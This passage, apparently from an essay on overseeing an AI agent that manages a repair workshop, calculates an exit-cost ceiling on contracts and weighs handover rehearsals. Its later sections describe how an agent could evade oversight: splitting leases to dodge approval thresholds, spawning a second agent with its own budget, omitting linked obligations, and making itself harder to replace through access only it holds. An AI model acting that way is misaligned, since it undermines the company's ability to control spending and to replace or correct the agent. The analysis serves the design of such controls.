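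At the short-notice prices, running the workshop from April to December would cost about $125,000 (R). The only alternative is to close it, so F is 0. The company wants to be free to stop if the expected benefit for those nine months, after paying for parts, is below $100,000. The ceiling is therefore $25,000.

The short-notice contracts already use $12,500 of that, and the agent should use the rest where it saves the most money. For each extra $1,000 of exit cost, a full-year contract saves about $32 a month on the van, $28 on the software and $21 on the workshop. The full-year workshop lease wouldn't fit under the ceiling anyway. The agent therefore takes the van and the software for the year and rents the workshop at short notice. The exit cost on March 31 is then $22,400, the remaining cost is $122,400 and the renewal threshold is $100,000. With full-year contracts for everything, the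 threshold would have been $72,000.

This flexibility costs an extra $500 a month in rent, or $6,000 if the workshop stays open all year. If the workshop fails so badly that the company would close it in March under any contract, the short-notice contract saves $22,000. The ceiling therefore saves money on average if the chance of such a failure is above about 21 percent. At 25 percent the company gains $1,000 on average, and at 10 percent it loses $3,200.

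The result may also be mediocre. Suppose the forecast in March is $85,000. Under the ceiling, the company stops and pays $22,400. With full-year contracts for everything, it would have continued at a loss of $32,900, because leaving would have cost $45,900. The ceiling leaves the company $9,000 better off, after subtracting the $1,500 of extra rent it has already paid.

Suppose that in January the agent sells 60 customers a one-year repair plan for $150 each, which adds $9,000 to the company's bank balance. If the workshop closes on March 31, the company owes refunds for nine of the twelve months, or $6,750, and the exit cost rises to $29,150. A spending limit would not count these refunds. The exit-cost ceiling has room for only 23 of these plans, so the agent should sell mostly three-month plans.

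In mid-March an employee rehearses a handover by taking over the bookings for two days, which costs about $1,000 in wages and slower service. The employee may discover, for instance, that the parts supplier sends its login codes to an address only the agent can open. Suppose a failed handover would close the workshop for two weeks and cost it $8,000. If there is a 15 percent chance that the company will replace the agent, a rehearsal that prevents the closure is worth $1,200 on average, slightly more than it costs.

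If the company renews, it should set a new ceiling, because R falls during the year. By the end of September only $40,800 remains to be spent. If the ceiling were still $25,000, the threshold could fall to $15,800, and the company would then continue a workshop expected to bring in less than half of what it cost.

### How an agent could split its commitments

Suppose the company had set no overall ceiling and had required approval only for contracts that last more than a month or commit it to more than $5,000. The landlord could offer nine separate one-month tenancies, from April to December, at $3,000 each. The agent could sign each one without approval, and together they would commit the company to the same $27,000 as the full-year lease. The caps on single transactions that Tomašev and colleagues suggest have this weakness too.

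Human buyers also split purchases to stay below spending thresholds, which US federal purchasing rules forbid officials to do. An agent may do it without intending to evade the rule. If orders above $5,000 wait two days for approval and smaller ones go through at once, an agent trying to save time will place smaller orders.

An overall ceiling applies to the nine tenancies together because it counts everything the company would owe, however many contracts the agent has signed. But if the agent starts a second agent with its own $25,000 ceiling, the company could owe $50,000, so all the agents working under one mandate should share one ceiling. The list will also understate the exit cost if it leaves out an automatic renewal whose notice deadline falls before the check-in.

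Contracts can also depend on each other. Suppose a supplier gives the workshop a $6,000 discount spread over three contracts and can reclaim all of it if the company ends any one of them. If the agent lists only each contract's own cancellation fee, it will leave out the $6,000. The company should therefore ask what it would owe if it stopped everything on the same day, instead of adding up the fees.

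Some commitments have no obvious price. If the agent tells a local newspaper that the workshop will be open until Christmas, the promise won't appear on any invoice. The company can list a rough estimate of the damage from breaking the promise, or require approval for any public statement about the future.

An agent can also stay under the ceiling while making itself harder to replace. When the fallback is another manager, the ceiling falls by the same amount as F. If the rehearsal shows that a new manager would cost $10,000 more than expected, the company has $10,000 less room for contracts.
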